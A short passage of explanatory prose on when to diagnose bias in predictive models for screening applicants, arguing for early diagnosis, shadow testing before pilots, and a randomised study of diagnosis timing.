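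Early diagnosis is therefore best for choices that are hard to undo later, such as what to predict, whose judgements to use as labels and whether to build a model at all. Late diagnosis is necessary to check whether a fix has worked. A shadow test is probably the most worthwhile kind, because it has much of the realism of a pilot with little risk to applicants. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center mentions a second shadow test, on fresh applications, between the reweighting and the pilot. Such a test might have revealed the reversal before anyone faced a needless investigation.

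Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by giving many teams the same task and data, and randomly choosing which teams see the gaps between groups before training and which see them only after building a first model. They would then compare the finished models on new people, and the hours each team spent.
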